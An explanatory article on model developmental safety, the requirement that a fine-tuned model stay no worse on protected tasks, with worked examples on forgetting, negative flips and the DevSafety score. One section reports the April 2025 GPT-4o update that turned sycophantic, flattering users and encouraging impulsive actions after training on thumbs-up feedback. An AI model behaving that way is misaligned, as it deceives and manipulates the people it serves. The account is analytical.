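# Model developmental safety: keeping a model's essential capabilities while adding new ones

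## What model developmental safety asks of a learning system

Model developmental safety requires each new version of a machine-learning model to perform at least as well as the previous version on every capability the developers have chosen to protect, while improving on something else. Suppose a car uses an image model to label the weather, so that the driving software can slow down when visibility is poor. The model recognises rain and snow well but often mistakes fog for an overcast sky. The engineers train it further on pictures of fog, and it now recognises fog far more often. They still have to check whether it recognises rain and snow as often as it did before. If it has become even slightly worse at snow, the update fails the requirement, however large the gain on fog.

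The *old model* is the version before the update, and it serves as the reference for the *new model*, the version after it. Fog is the *target task*, the capability that the engineers want to add or improve. Rain and snow are *protected tasks*, existing capabilities that the update must not make worse. A task can be as small as recognising snow. Recognising rain is a separate task, and the new model has to pass on each one, so a better score on rain can't make up for a worse one on snow.

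The requirement covers only the tasks that engineers list as protected. If they list rain and snow but don't think of partly cloudy skies, a new model that handles partly cloudy skies very badly can still pass. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves. They warn that when a rule accepts an update because old capabilities have survived, losses in skills that nobody tested may go unnoticed.

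### Training, loss and forgetting

The image model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a program feeds the network an example with a known answer, computes a *loss* (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps many thousands of times. *Fine-tuning* is training that starts from the parameters of an existing model, usually with far less data than the original training used. The engineers are fine-tuning their weather model when they retrain it on fog.

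The engineers ultimately care about the error rate, the share of pictures that the model labels wrongly. Training can't use the error rate directly, because a tiny change to one parameter leaves almost every answer the same, so the error rate doesn't show which direction is better. Training therefore uses a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error rate. The usual choice is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives "snowy" a probability of 0.9 on a snowy picture, the cross-entropy is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30.

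Cross-entropy and the error rate usually move together, but one can fall while the other rises. Suppose a model chooses between two labels for each of two snowy pictures. The old model gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on both, so it gets both right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.60. The new model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the first picture and 0.45 on the second. Its average cross-entropy drops to 0.42, but it gets the second picture wrong. Anyone who trains on cross-entropy and then judges the update by counting mistakes has to account for this difference.

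Engineers also divide their labelled pictures into separate sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the parameters and the *validation set* to choose among candidate models, such as versions trained at different speeds or for different lengths of time. They keep the *test set* aside until the end, because a network can partly memorise its training pictures, and because the model that does best on the validation set probably owes some of its lead to luck. Rare conditions leave few pictures for each set. The driving pictures that the inventors of the requirement used included only 57 foggy ones for training, 43 for validation and 43 for testing, compared with 29,865 clear-weather pictures for training alone.

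Fine-tuning a network only on pictures of fog can make it worse at handling snow. The network uses the same parameters for all its tasks, and the loss measures only its performance on fog, so nothing prevents a change that lowers the loss from harming its performance on snow. This effect is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then trained it on adding two, and it rapidly lost the sums it had learned first.

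*Continual learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on one task after another without such losses. Its methods fall roughly into three families:

- Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss when the parameters, or the model's answers, drift away from their old values. Some versions penalise most heavily the parameters that mattered most to earlier tasks.
- Replay keeps a store of old examples and mixes them into the new training.
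- Other methods add parameters. The new task gets fresh capacity of its own, and the older parameters stay fixed or change very little.

Many systems combine these methods. They all reduce forgetting, but the model may still do worse on snow than it did before. An engineer who increases the penalty or replays more old pictures will probably preserve more of the old skill and gain less of the new one, but the penalty itself doesn't ensure that performance on every protected task stays at or above its old level.

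### How CLIP classifies a picture

The research that introduced model developmental safety used CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained both encoders on captioned pictures from the internet, with a loss that is lower when a picture's list is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

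This gives a way to classify pictures without building a classifier. The engineers write one sentence for each label, such as "the weather is foggy" and "the weather is rainy". The text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the image encoder does the same with the picture. The program scales every list to length one, multiplies the picture's list by each sentence's list entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and the program picks the label whose sentence has the highest sum. To get probabilities, it divides each sum by a small constant, the *temperature* (0.05 in the driving experiments), applies the exponential function, and rescales the results to add up to one.

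The following numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one CLIP uses. The picture shows a street in the rain, and fine-tuning on fog has moved the embeddings of all kinds of greyish pictures closer to the embedding of the sentence describing fog.

| Sentence | Similarity, old model | Probability, old model | Similarity, new model | Probability, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the weather is rainy" | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
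| "the weather is foggy" | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| "the weather is clear" | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The answer changes from right to wrong and the cross-entropy doubles, from 0.54 to 1.09, although the picture is exactly as similar to the rainy sentence as before. CLIP chooses the label whose sentence is most similar to the picture, so it can lose the ability to recognize rain when pictures of rain become too similar to the foggy sentence, even if their similarity to the rainy sentence doesn't change. For the same reason, freezing the parameters doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities. Engineers can add a label to CLIP without training, by writing one more sentence, and that sentence may be a closer match than the right one for some pictures that CLIP used to label correctly.

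### Where the idea came from

Li, Yu and colleagues named the requirement in *Model Developmental Safety* (2024). The researchers, from Texas A&M University, the University of Iowa, Ohio State University and General Motors, posted the paper in October 2024 and presented a version at a NeurIPS workshop that year. They argued that continual learning methods trade off performance on old tasks against performance on new ones to reach a good average, which isn't enough for many applications.

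Li and colleagues' argument is largely about money and labour. When an update fails to preserve what the old model could do, they point to "substantial expenses in the re-improving and re-validation of existing properties". Before a carmaker puts a perception model into cars, for example, it has to gather evidence that the model works in conditions such as rain, snow, night and tunnels, and much of that evidence comes from slow and costly testing. In ordinary software, engineers who change one module can often limit the new tests to that module and whatever depends on it. But fine-tuning can change parameters throughout a network, so in principle any answer may have changed, and the earlier tests are only weak evidence of how the updated model behaves.

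If the tests then show that the model has become worse at recognizing rain, the engineers must collect rainy pictures, fine-tune again and test again. That update could in turn make the model worse at recognizing snow, so a company could repeat the process several times before it has a model it is willing to release. Li and colleagues wanted to build the condition into the training procedure, so that it searches for a model that is better at recognizing fog only among models that are no worse at rain, snow and the rest.

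Strict retention predates 2024. Pu and colleagues trace the use of retained capabilities as a condition for accepting an update to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2011, and Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, name his PowerPlay system as an early precursor. PowerPlay searches for a new problem that its current solver can't yet handle, together with a change to the solver that handles it, and accepts the change only if the solver still solves every earlier problem. This resembles protecting rain while adding fog, but PowerPlay keeps a list of particular problems that the solver has already solved. A weather model never gets all rainy pictures right, and its engineers care about pictures that haven't been taken yet. The 2024 condition is therefore statistical and requires that the new model's expected loss on each protected task not exceed the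 old model's.

### What "safety" means in the name

Model developmental safety concerns the step from one version of a model to the next, where the danger is that the new version loses something the old one could do. Its inventors distinguish it from *AI safety*, which usually refers to the whole effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Besides the driving pictures, they tested their method on photographs of indoor and outdoor places, where the target was to recognise dressing rooms and the protected tasks were to recognise the other 364 kinds of scene. The requirement is the same there, even though mistaking a dressing room for a closet hardly ever harms anyone.

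A model can satisfy the requirement and still be dangerous, because the standard is the old model's performance, which may be bad. If the old model misses a third of all snowy scenes, a new model that also misses a third of them passes. Comparing the two versions can't show whether that miss rate is acceptable on a public road.

Still, the two meanings of safety overlap. The inventors count safety features that a maker has already validated among the things an update should retain, and a developer can put such a feature on the list of protected tasks. It might be detecting pedestrians for a driving system, or refusing dangerous requests for a language model. Gong and colleagues describe how a fine-tuned model may gain capability while becoming less reliable at refusing such requests or protecting private information. They cite Li and colleagues among the studies that show why developers should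 evaluate capability and safety separately. They also insist that a model can forget a capability without violating any safety constraint. That seems right, so whether a safety behavior is protected depends on whether the developer lists it. A developer who protects only scores in arithmetic and translation, for example, gets no assurance about refusals.

The paper's April 2025 revision uses less of the language of safety. Its new title replaces "safety-centric" with "retention-centric", and it uses "cost-sensitive applications" where the workshop abstract used "safety-critical domains". The revision keeps the requirement's name, but the new wording fits better because nothing in the requirement refers to harm.

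Later work on the mathematics of training moved further away from the term "safety". *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the original paper, calls the problem "continual learning with non-forgetting constraints" and tests a new algorithm on it and on a fairness problem. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025) presents its experiments under the same heading but keeps the older name for the constraints. The mathematics in both papers would be the same without the word "safety".

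## How an improvement can hide a loss

Engineers can fine-tune a weather model on fog, make it worse at snow, and release it without noticing. The damage happens during training, but they miss it because of how they test, so training and testing need separate fixes.

### Why a model gets worse at old tasks

The *gradient* of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the fog loss and (−0.5, 1) for the snow loss. A step of size *s* on the fog loss lowers the first parameter by *s* and leaves the second unchanged. The fog loss falls by about *s*, but the snow loss rises by about 0.5*s* because the first number in its gradient is −0.5. If *s* is 0.01, the fog loss falls by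 about 0.01 and the snow loss rises by about 0.005.

The same calculation works for millions of parameters. It multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products, which here gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5. A small step that helps fog also helps snow when the sum is positive, but harms snow when the sum is negative. This harm is called *gradient interference*.

The two tasks can interfere even though they are compatible. Lowering both parameters by *s* would still reduce the fog loss by *s*, and it would also reduce the snow loss by 0.5*s*. But the second parameter has no effect on the fog loss, so training on fog alone doesn't change it. Gradient projection, a continual learning method, adjusts each training step to avoid this interference.

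These figures hold only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 examples of a Chinese stance-detection task, in which the model judges whether a text supports or opposes something, and measured four older abilities, including arithmetic word problems and everyday physical reasoning. At the lowest rate, accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 percentage points, and the old tasks lost 0.1 points on average. At a rate thirty times higher, the new task gained 9.7 points and the old tasks lost 3.0 on average, with the largest loss on any one of them being 19.6. At a hundred times the lowest rate, the model got worse at every task, including the new one. Each figure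 averages only two runs, and the new-task gains at the rates in between were erratic, but the losses on old tasks grew with each increase in the learning rate.

The pattern of losses also depends on what the model is learning. When Cho and colleagues trained a different model on medical exam questions, its accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose by about six points, compared with about one point after training on the stance task. A developer therefore can't infer from one harmless update that the next will be harmless.

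When a model uses one label more often, it must use others less, as in the CLIP example, where a street in the rain became "foggy". A model that becomes more likely to answer "foggy" will give that label to some pictures it used to label differently, most obviously overcast ones. Part of an apparent gain on fog may come from this shift, without the model getting any better at telling fog from cloud. The losses can outnumber the gains. Suppose the old model recognised 17 of the 43 foggy test pictures and all 1,239 overcast ones. If the new model recognises 39 of the foggy pictures but mislabels 5% of the overcast ones as foggy, it has gained 22 correct answers and lost 62.

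Li and colleagues recorded a loss of this kind when they tried to improve recognition of overcast skies. One of their comparison methods added the loss on protected examples to the training loss, with the same fixed weight for every protected task. With 1,000 examples per protected task, it raised accuracy on overcast pictures from 73.6% to 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst-affected protected class fell by about 30 points, averaged over five runs. They don't trace which labels the misclassified pictures received. The most likely explanation is competition between labels, since a model that labels every unclear picture "overcast" will get nearly all overcast pictures right and many others wrong.

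The third cause is that a condition can be rare in the update data. A training loss is usually an average over examples, so a condition that makes up a thousandth of the pictures contributes about a thousandth of the total. In the driving data, only 57 of the 49,521 pictures labelled for weather show fog. If the loss on every foggy picture rose from 1 to 2, the average would rise by only about 0.001. Li and colleagues used batches of 256 pictures. If each batch were drawn at random, about three out of four training steps would include no foggy pictures.

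Rare cases are hard to protect because there may be too few examples to define a meaningful constraint. When Li and colleagues tried to improve a model's recognition of overcast weather, they protected its recognition of the other weather conditions except fog, because they had too few foggy pictures. When they worked on tunnels, they left out gas stations for the same reason.

Including old examples helps, but it matters which ones. Cho and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the stance task and tested it on four old tasks that supplied no training examples. With only the new data, average accuracy on those four tasks fell by 4.3 points. With examples from one other old task mixed in, it still fell by 4.0 points. With examples from four other old tasks, it rose by 0.9 points. The gain on the new task was close to 28 points in all three cases, so a developer who looked only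 at that gain couldn't have told the three updates apart.

### How an average conceals the loss

An update to the weather model could raise accuracy on clear pictures by 2 points, lower it on snowy pictures by 10, and change nothing else. The test set has 8,873 pictures, of which 5,346 are clear and 769 are snowy. The new model would get about 107 more clear pictures right and about 77 more snowy pictures wrong, a net gain of 30 that raises overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. With the same gain on clear pictures, accuracy on snowy pictures could drop by almost 14 points before overall accuracy began to fall. The test set has only 43 foggy pictures, so a gain of 0.8 points on clear pictures would make up for going from recognising every foggy picture to recognising none.

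Computing the accuracy for each condition separately and averaging the six results makes snow count as much as clear weather. This reveals the loss in the invented case, where the average falls by 1.3 points, but it doesn't always work, and in one of the real updates by Li and colleagues it didn't. That update targeted fog and again used the comparison method with a fixed weight, this time with 4,000 examples per protected task. The table gives the average changes over five runs, and the last column gives the equivalent numbers of pictures, calculated from those changes.

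| Condition | Test pictures | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correct answers (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,346 | −1.9 | −101 |
| Overcast | 1,239 | +6.7 | +83 |
| Snowy | 769 | +3.3 | +25 |
| Rainy | 738 | +0.8 | +6 |
| Partly cloudy | 738 | +12.5 | +92 |
| Foggy (target) | 43 | +5.6 | +2 |

The average of the six accuracies rises by 4.5 points, and accuracy over all the pictures rises by about 1.2. The update is good by either measure and also improves the target, but it fails the requirement because the model has become worse at recognising clear weather, the most common condition on the road. Some teams might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for the gains, but a team that looks only at an average won't know about it.

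With a weight a hundred times larger, the same method lowered accuracy on fog, which the update was supposed to improve, by 16.7 points and accuracy on clear weather by 1.1 points. The average of the six accuracies still rose by 1.7 points because accuracy on overcast, partly cloudy and snowy pictures improved so much.

### Negative flips

Reporting each condition separately exposes the loss on clear weather, but accuracy on snowy pictures is itself an average over 769 pictures. A new model can recognise exactly as many of them as the old one and fail on different ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, gave the name *negative flip* to an example that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test examples that flip this way:

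NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old answer = correct label, and new answer ≠ correct label]

Here N is the number of test examples, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A *positive flip* is an old mistake that the new model corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a gain of one percentage point could come from 1% positive flips and no negative flips, or from 11% positive flips and 10% negative flips.

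Flips occur even when engineers make no deliberate changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, trained on the same pictures from different random starting parameters. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If half of these differences count as negative flips, the rate is 5.2%. A company that replaced one copy with the other would lose about one in fifteen of its previously correct answers, even though overall accuracy stayed the same.

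An update can produce negative flips even when the new model is much better than the old one. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152 cuts the error rate sharply but still gives a negative flip rate of 3%. To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. That product is the negative flip rate one would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. For the two copies of ResNet-152, it is about 17%. The observed rate of 5.2% is roughly a third of that, so the two copies share many of their mistakes, but far from all of them.

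Keeping all the old training data doesn't remove the flips either. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) retrained text classifiers on all the old data plus new examples or new categories. In one experiment with voice assistant requests, the number of categories grew from 47 to 60. Overall accuracy rose, but the new classifier misclassified some requests that the old one had gotten right. Schumann and colleagues point out that users notice at once when a familiar command stops working, but notice the improvement in average accuracy only over time.

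A model can have negative flips and still meet the requirement of model developmental safety. If the old and new models each recognise 600 of the 769 snowy pictures, the new one hasn't become worse at recognising snow by this measure, even if dozens of answers have changed. This seems right for weather, because the requirement concerns future pictures, but it is less convincing for facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning the name of one American president doesn't compensate for forgetting another. A developer who agrees has to protect more narrowly defined tasks or count flips as well.

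### Flips in language models

Language models have flips too. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, showed this with open models from 2023 and earlier. They imitated a company that builds a product on someone else's model. They added a small set of parameters, called an *adapter*, to an old base model and fine-tuned those parameters for one task, then repeated the process on the base model's successor. In the table's tests, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), chooses between two ways of doing a physical task (PIQA) or solves school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The last column is the negative flip rate divided by the old model's accuracy.

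| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate | Share of old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 15% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |

In the first row, accuracy hardly changes, although one test question in ten went from right to wrong. In the third row, the new model is much better at mathematics but fails on about a third of the problems the old one solved. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more negative flips when the two versions were close in accuracy, as they usually are in a routine update.

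They also trained a second adapter to reduce the flips. It starts from the new model's adapter. For each word it predicts wrongly, training moves it towards the old model's prediction, and for the rest, towards the new model's. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, the negative flip rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method worked less well when the old model was weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and training its successor to stay compatible with it lowered accuracy by 3 points and removed almost no flips.

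Multiple-choice tests exaggerate these rates, because some of the old model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues note that two models that flip a coin on every two-option question would show a negative flip rate of 25%. Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks among the *k* options at random. If the old model's error rate is *e*, then *e*/(*k* − 1) of its answers are correct by luck. Multiplying that by the new model's error rate gives the flip rate expected from guessing alone, which they subtract from the observed rate. Applied to the Llama update, this formula removes about 2.5 of the 10.3 points on HellaSwag, which has four options, and about 6.3 of the 11.6 on PIQA, which has two. The corrected figures are estimates, because real models don't guess entirely at random.

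Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected measure to almost 30 combinations of a model and a later stage of training, using 12 public tests divided into nearly 100 subjects. They found less forgetting than they had expected from the continual learning literature. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate losses overall. The largest were in questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved. Training a base model to reason step by step greatly improved mathematics and logic but again caused a large loss on culture. Bigger models tended to forget less. An overall score would combine the gains in mathematics with the losses on culture, so it could well rise despite those losses.

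The measure has two weaknesses. First, Harmon and colleagues let the models choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would probably have given some different answers on a second run, and the correction removes only the changes due to blind guessing. Second, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues note that a model specialised in programming may follow its answer about a president with code, which makes the answer hard to extract. This second weakness matters less to someone judging an update, because a user who can't get the right answer is no better off if the model still has the knowledge.

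Accuracy can stay almost the same after a very short update even though dozens of answers change. In the newest measurement, Cho and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on 256 medical exam questions and tested it before and after on 512 questions from each of the four old tasks. On average over two runs, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Out of 2,048 questions, the model lost about 73 correct answers and gained about 74, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. These figures include lucky guesses, and the model is small, so they don't give a rate for large commercial systems.

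### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, too eager to please the user. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

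The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In this kind of training, a program scores the model's responses with several *reward signals*, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable response to a better one, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

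The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could also block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who had talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the model.

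None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. Including more users in the test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

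OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published no figures on how much more sycophantic the new version was, so outsiders can't compare the loss with the gains. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block future releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

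## Stating the requirement, and how it differs from a forgetting score

The GPT-4o update showed that release tests can't catch a loss that none of them measures. To check that an update has made nothing essential worse, developers first have to write down which capabilities are essential and what counts as worse. Li and colleagues express "no worse" as an inequality and leave developers to choose the capabilities it applies to.

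### Definition 1

Suppose a developer has m protected tasks, numbered from 1 to m. Under Li and colleagues' Definition 1, the new model meets the requirement if

L_k(w_new, D_k) ≤ L_k(w_old, D_k) for every k = 1, …, m

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w_old and w_new are the parameters of the old and new models.
- D_k is the distribution of examples for task k. If the task is recognising snow, D_k covers all the snowy scenes that the car's camera might encounter, each with its correct label and in proportion to how often it occurs.
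- L_k(w, D_k) is the expected loss, meaning the average loss over all of D_k for a model with parameters w.
- "For every k" means that the inequality has to hold for each task separately.

Nobody can compute the expected loss on D_k exactly, because most of the scenes in D_k haven't been photographed. Engineers estimate it from the pictures they have, so their test can pass a model that violates the definition or fail one that satisfies it.

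The definition doesn't cover the target task, so an unchanged copy of the old model always satisfies it. There may be no model that satisfies it and also recognises fog better than the old model.

### The DevSafety score and the retention ratio

To test a finished model, Li and colleagues measure its accuracy on each protected task and take the smallest improvement:

DevSafety = min over k of [Acc_k(new) − Acc_k(old)]

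Acc_k is the accuracy on the test examples for task k. If accuracy rises by 5 points on rain and 0.2 points on snow, the DevSafety score is 0.2 points. If accuracy also falls by 0.1 points on clear weather, the score is −0.1 points, despite the gains on rain and snow. The model passes if the score is zero or higher.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. Li and colleagues therefore repeat each experiment five times and report the *retention ratio*, the share of runs with a DevSafety score of at least zero. The average score is less informative because it can be positive even when some runs fail. In one experiment aimed at overcast skies, with 2,000 examples per protected task, the average DevSafety score was +0.12 points, but two of the five models had become worse at some protected task, so the retention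 ratio was 60%.

The retention ratio describes a training procedure, so it mainly helps in choosing one. A developer releasing a single model has to check that model's own score. With five runs, the ratio is a rough guide, because a procedure that passes only 55% of the time will still pass all five runs about one time in twenty. The ratio also needs to be read alongside the target accuracy, because a procedure that leaves the model unchanged has a retention ratio of 100%.

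### What the developer still has to choose

The inequality protects only the capabilities that the developer lists. In a classifier, omitting one can also hide damage caused by the target task. Li and colleagues measure accuracy for each weather condition only on pictures that show that condition. If the new model labels a rainy street "foggy", the mistake lowers its accuracy on rain but not on fog. If rain weren't on the list, the mistake wouldn't affect the DevSafety score. In their experiment on tunnels, where gas stations weren't protected, a model could label every gas station a tunnel and still pass. A developer should therefore try to protect every label that the target might be confused with.

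A long list can also block useful updates, because each entry is another condition the new model must meet. Following Li and colleagues' argument about money, a company could protect a capability only if losing part of it would force the company to retrain or revalidate the model. In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) discuss constraints on "egregious examples", cases that would be particularly embarrassing to get wrong. They advise extreme care with these constraints because adding them can leave no solution.

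#### How finely to divide the tasks

A developer can protect snow as a single task, or protect snow by day and snow at night as separate tasks. The invented results below show why this choice matters.

| Snowy pictures | Number | Old model correct | New model correct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 600 | 480 (80%) | 510 (85%) | +5 |
| At night | 200 | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) | −10 |
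| All | 800 | 630 (78.75%) | 640 (80%) | +1.25 |

If snow is a single task, the update passes. If day and night are separate tasks, it fails by 10 points.

The new model's error rate limits how much damage a broad task can hide, because every example the new model gets wrong may be one the old model got right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) describes a classifier whose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. At worst, the new version gets 9% of the examples newly wrong and 10% newly right. A condition that made up 9% of the task could then go from always right to always wrong while the task's accuracy rose. The limit is higher for a less accurate model. In an example by Goh and colleagues, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, and up to 25% of the examples could be newly wrong.

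Narrow tasks also protect against changes in the mix of conditions. The expected loss on snow is a weighted average of the losses by day and at night, so a new model that is no worse on either is also no worse on any mixture of the two. But a model that is no worse on one mixture can be worse on another. The update passed on the test set in the table, where a quarter of the pictures show night scenes. If half the snowy driving in a northern winter happens at night, the same update lowers accuracy on snow from 77.5% to 75%.

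Dividing the tasks further leaves fewer examples in each. The driving test set has only 43 foggy pictures, so a single picture changes the accuracy on fog by 2.3 points, and accuracy would be even noisier if fog by day and fog at night were separate tasks. If each picture is its own task, the requirement forbids every negative flip. That may be reasonable for a short list of known, unacceptable failures, such as the 100 egregious examples that Goh and colleagues mention requiring a classifier to get right. Applied to thousands of ordinary pictures, the requirement would reject almost every update, since even good updates usually get some previously correct pictures wrong. A sensible division probably depends on why the developer wants to protect each capability. For example, if a carmaker validated its model on snow at night with separate road tests, snow at night should be a separate task.

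#### Which loss to use

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate, and Definition 1 requires that accuracy not fall on any protected task. This loss is easy to explain but treats all mistakes alike. A car will still slow down if it mistakes snow for rain, but not if it mistakes snow for clear weather. Suppose the old model mislabels 20 of 100 snowy pictures, all as rainy, and the new model mislabels 20, all as clear. Accuracy hasn't changed, and the developer will detect the difference only with a loss that penalises "clear" more heavily. Cross-entropy accounts for the model's confidence, which matters if the driving software uses the probabilities as well as the label. Training needs a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy in any case, but a developer who promises customers that accuracy won't fall has to test accuracy.

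The loss also depends on which answers the model may choose from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network that learns handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In a *multi-head* evaluation, the tester tells the network which pair each picture belongs to, so it only has to choose between those two digits. In a *single-head* evaluation, it has to choose among all the digits it has learned so far, which is much harder. If a weather model's test on rain leaves out the label "foggy", the test can't detect that the model now mistakes rainy streets for foggy ones. The evaluator has to test both versions of the model with the label list each uses in service.

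#### Which old model, and how much tolerance

The usual reference is the version in service, because customers rely on it and the existing validation evidence is about it. If an earlier update made that version worse at snow, though, the new model doesn't have to recover the loss. A developer could instead compare the new model with the best past result on each task. This would preserve every gain, but the best results for snow and rain may come from different versions. In that case, no model has met all the conditions at once, and perhaps none can. When the reference is a single old model, that model itself always meets them.

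The *tolerance* is the largest loss on a protected task that the evaluator will accept. Li and colleagues set it to zero. With a tolerance ε_k for task k, the condition becomes

L_k(w_new, D_k) − L_k(w_old, D_k) ≤ ε_k

With a tolerance of zero, nobody has to argue about how small a loss must be to count as harmless, and small losses can't accumulate from one update to the next. But few engineers would give up a gain of 30 points on fog because of a real loss of 0.1 points on snow. On a test set with 769 snowy pictures, each picture counts for 0.13 points, so a strict test can depend on a single answer. A developer can set a different tolerance for each task, tight for snow and looser for partly cloudy skies. It is better to set these before seeing the results, because a developer who has seen them may be tempted to choose tolerances that let the new model pass.

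### The scores that continual learning uses

Researchers in continual learning had ways of measuring forgetting long before 2024. Two of the best known come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. A model learns T tasks one after another, and after each task the researchers test it on all of them. R_{i,j} is its accuracy on task j after it has finished learning task i. The *average accuracy* is the mean over all tasks at the end of training:

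ACC = (1/T) × Σ R_{T,i}, summed over i = 1, …, T

*Backward transfer* compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

A negative value means that the earlier tasks have become worse on average.

Chaudhry and colleagues replaced the accuracy just after learning with the best accuracy at any earlier stage. If a_{l,j} is the accuracy on task j after training on task l, then the forgetting on task j after task k is

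f_j = (largest a_{l,j} for l = 1, …, k − 1) − a_{k,j}

The *forgetting measure* F_k is the mean of f_j over the k − 1 earlier tasks. Lower values are better, and a negative value means that the model has exceeded its earlier best on average.

The next table applies these scores to an update of a model with three protected tasks, assuming that the old model's accuracy on each task is both its accuracy when it first learned the task and its best so far.

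| Protected task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 93% | +3 |
| Rain | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Snow | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| Mean | 80% | 81.7% | +1.7 |
| DevSafety score | | | −2 |

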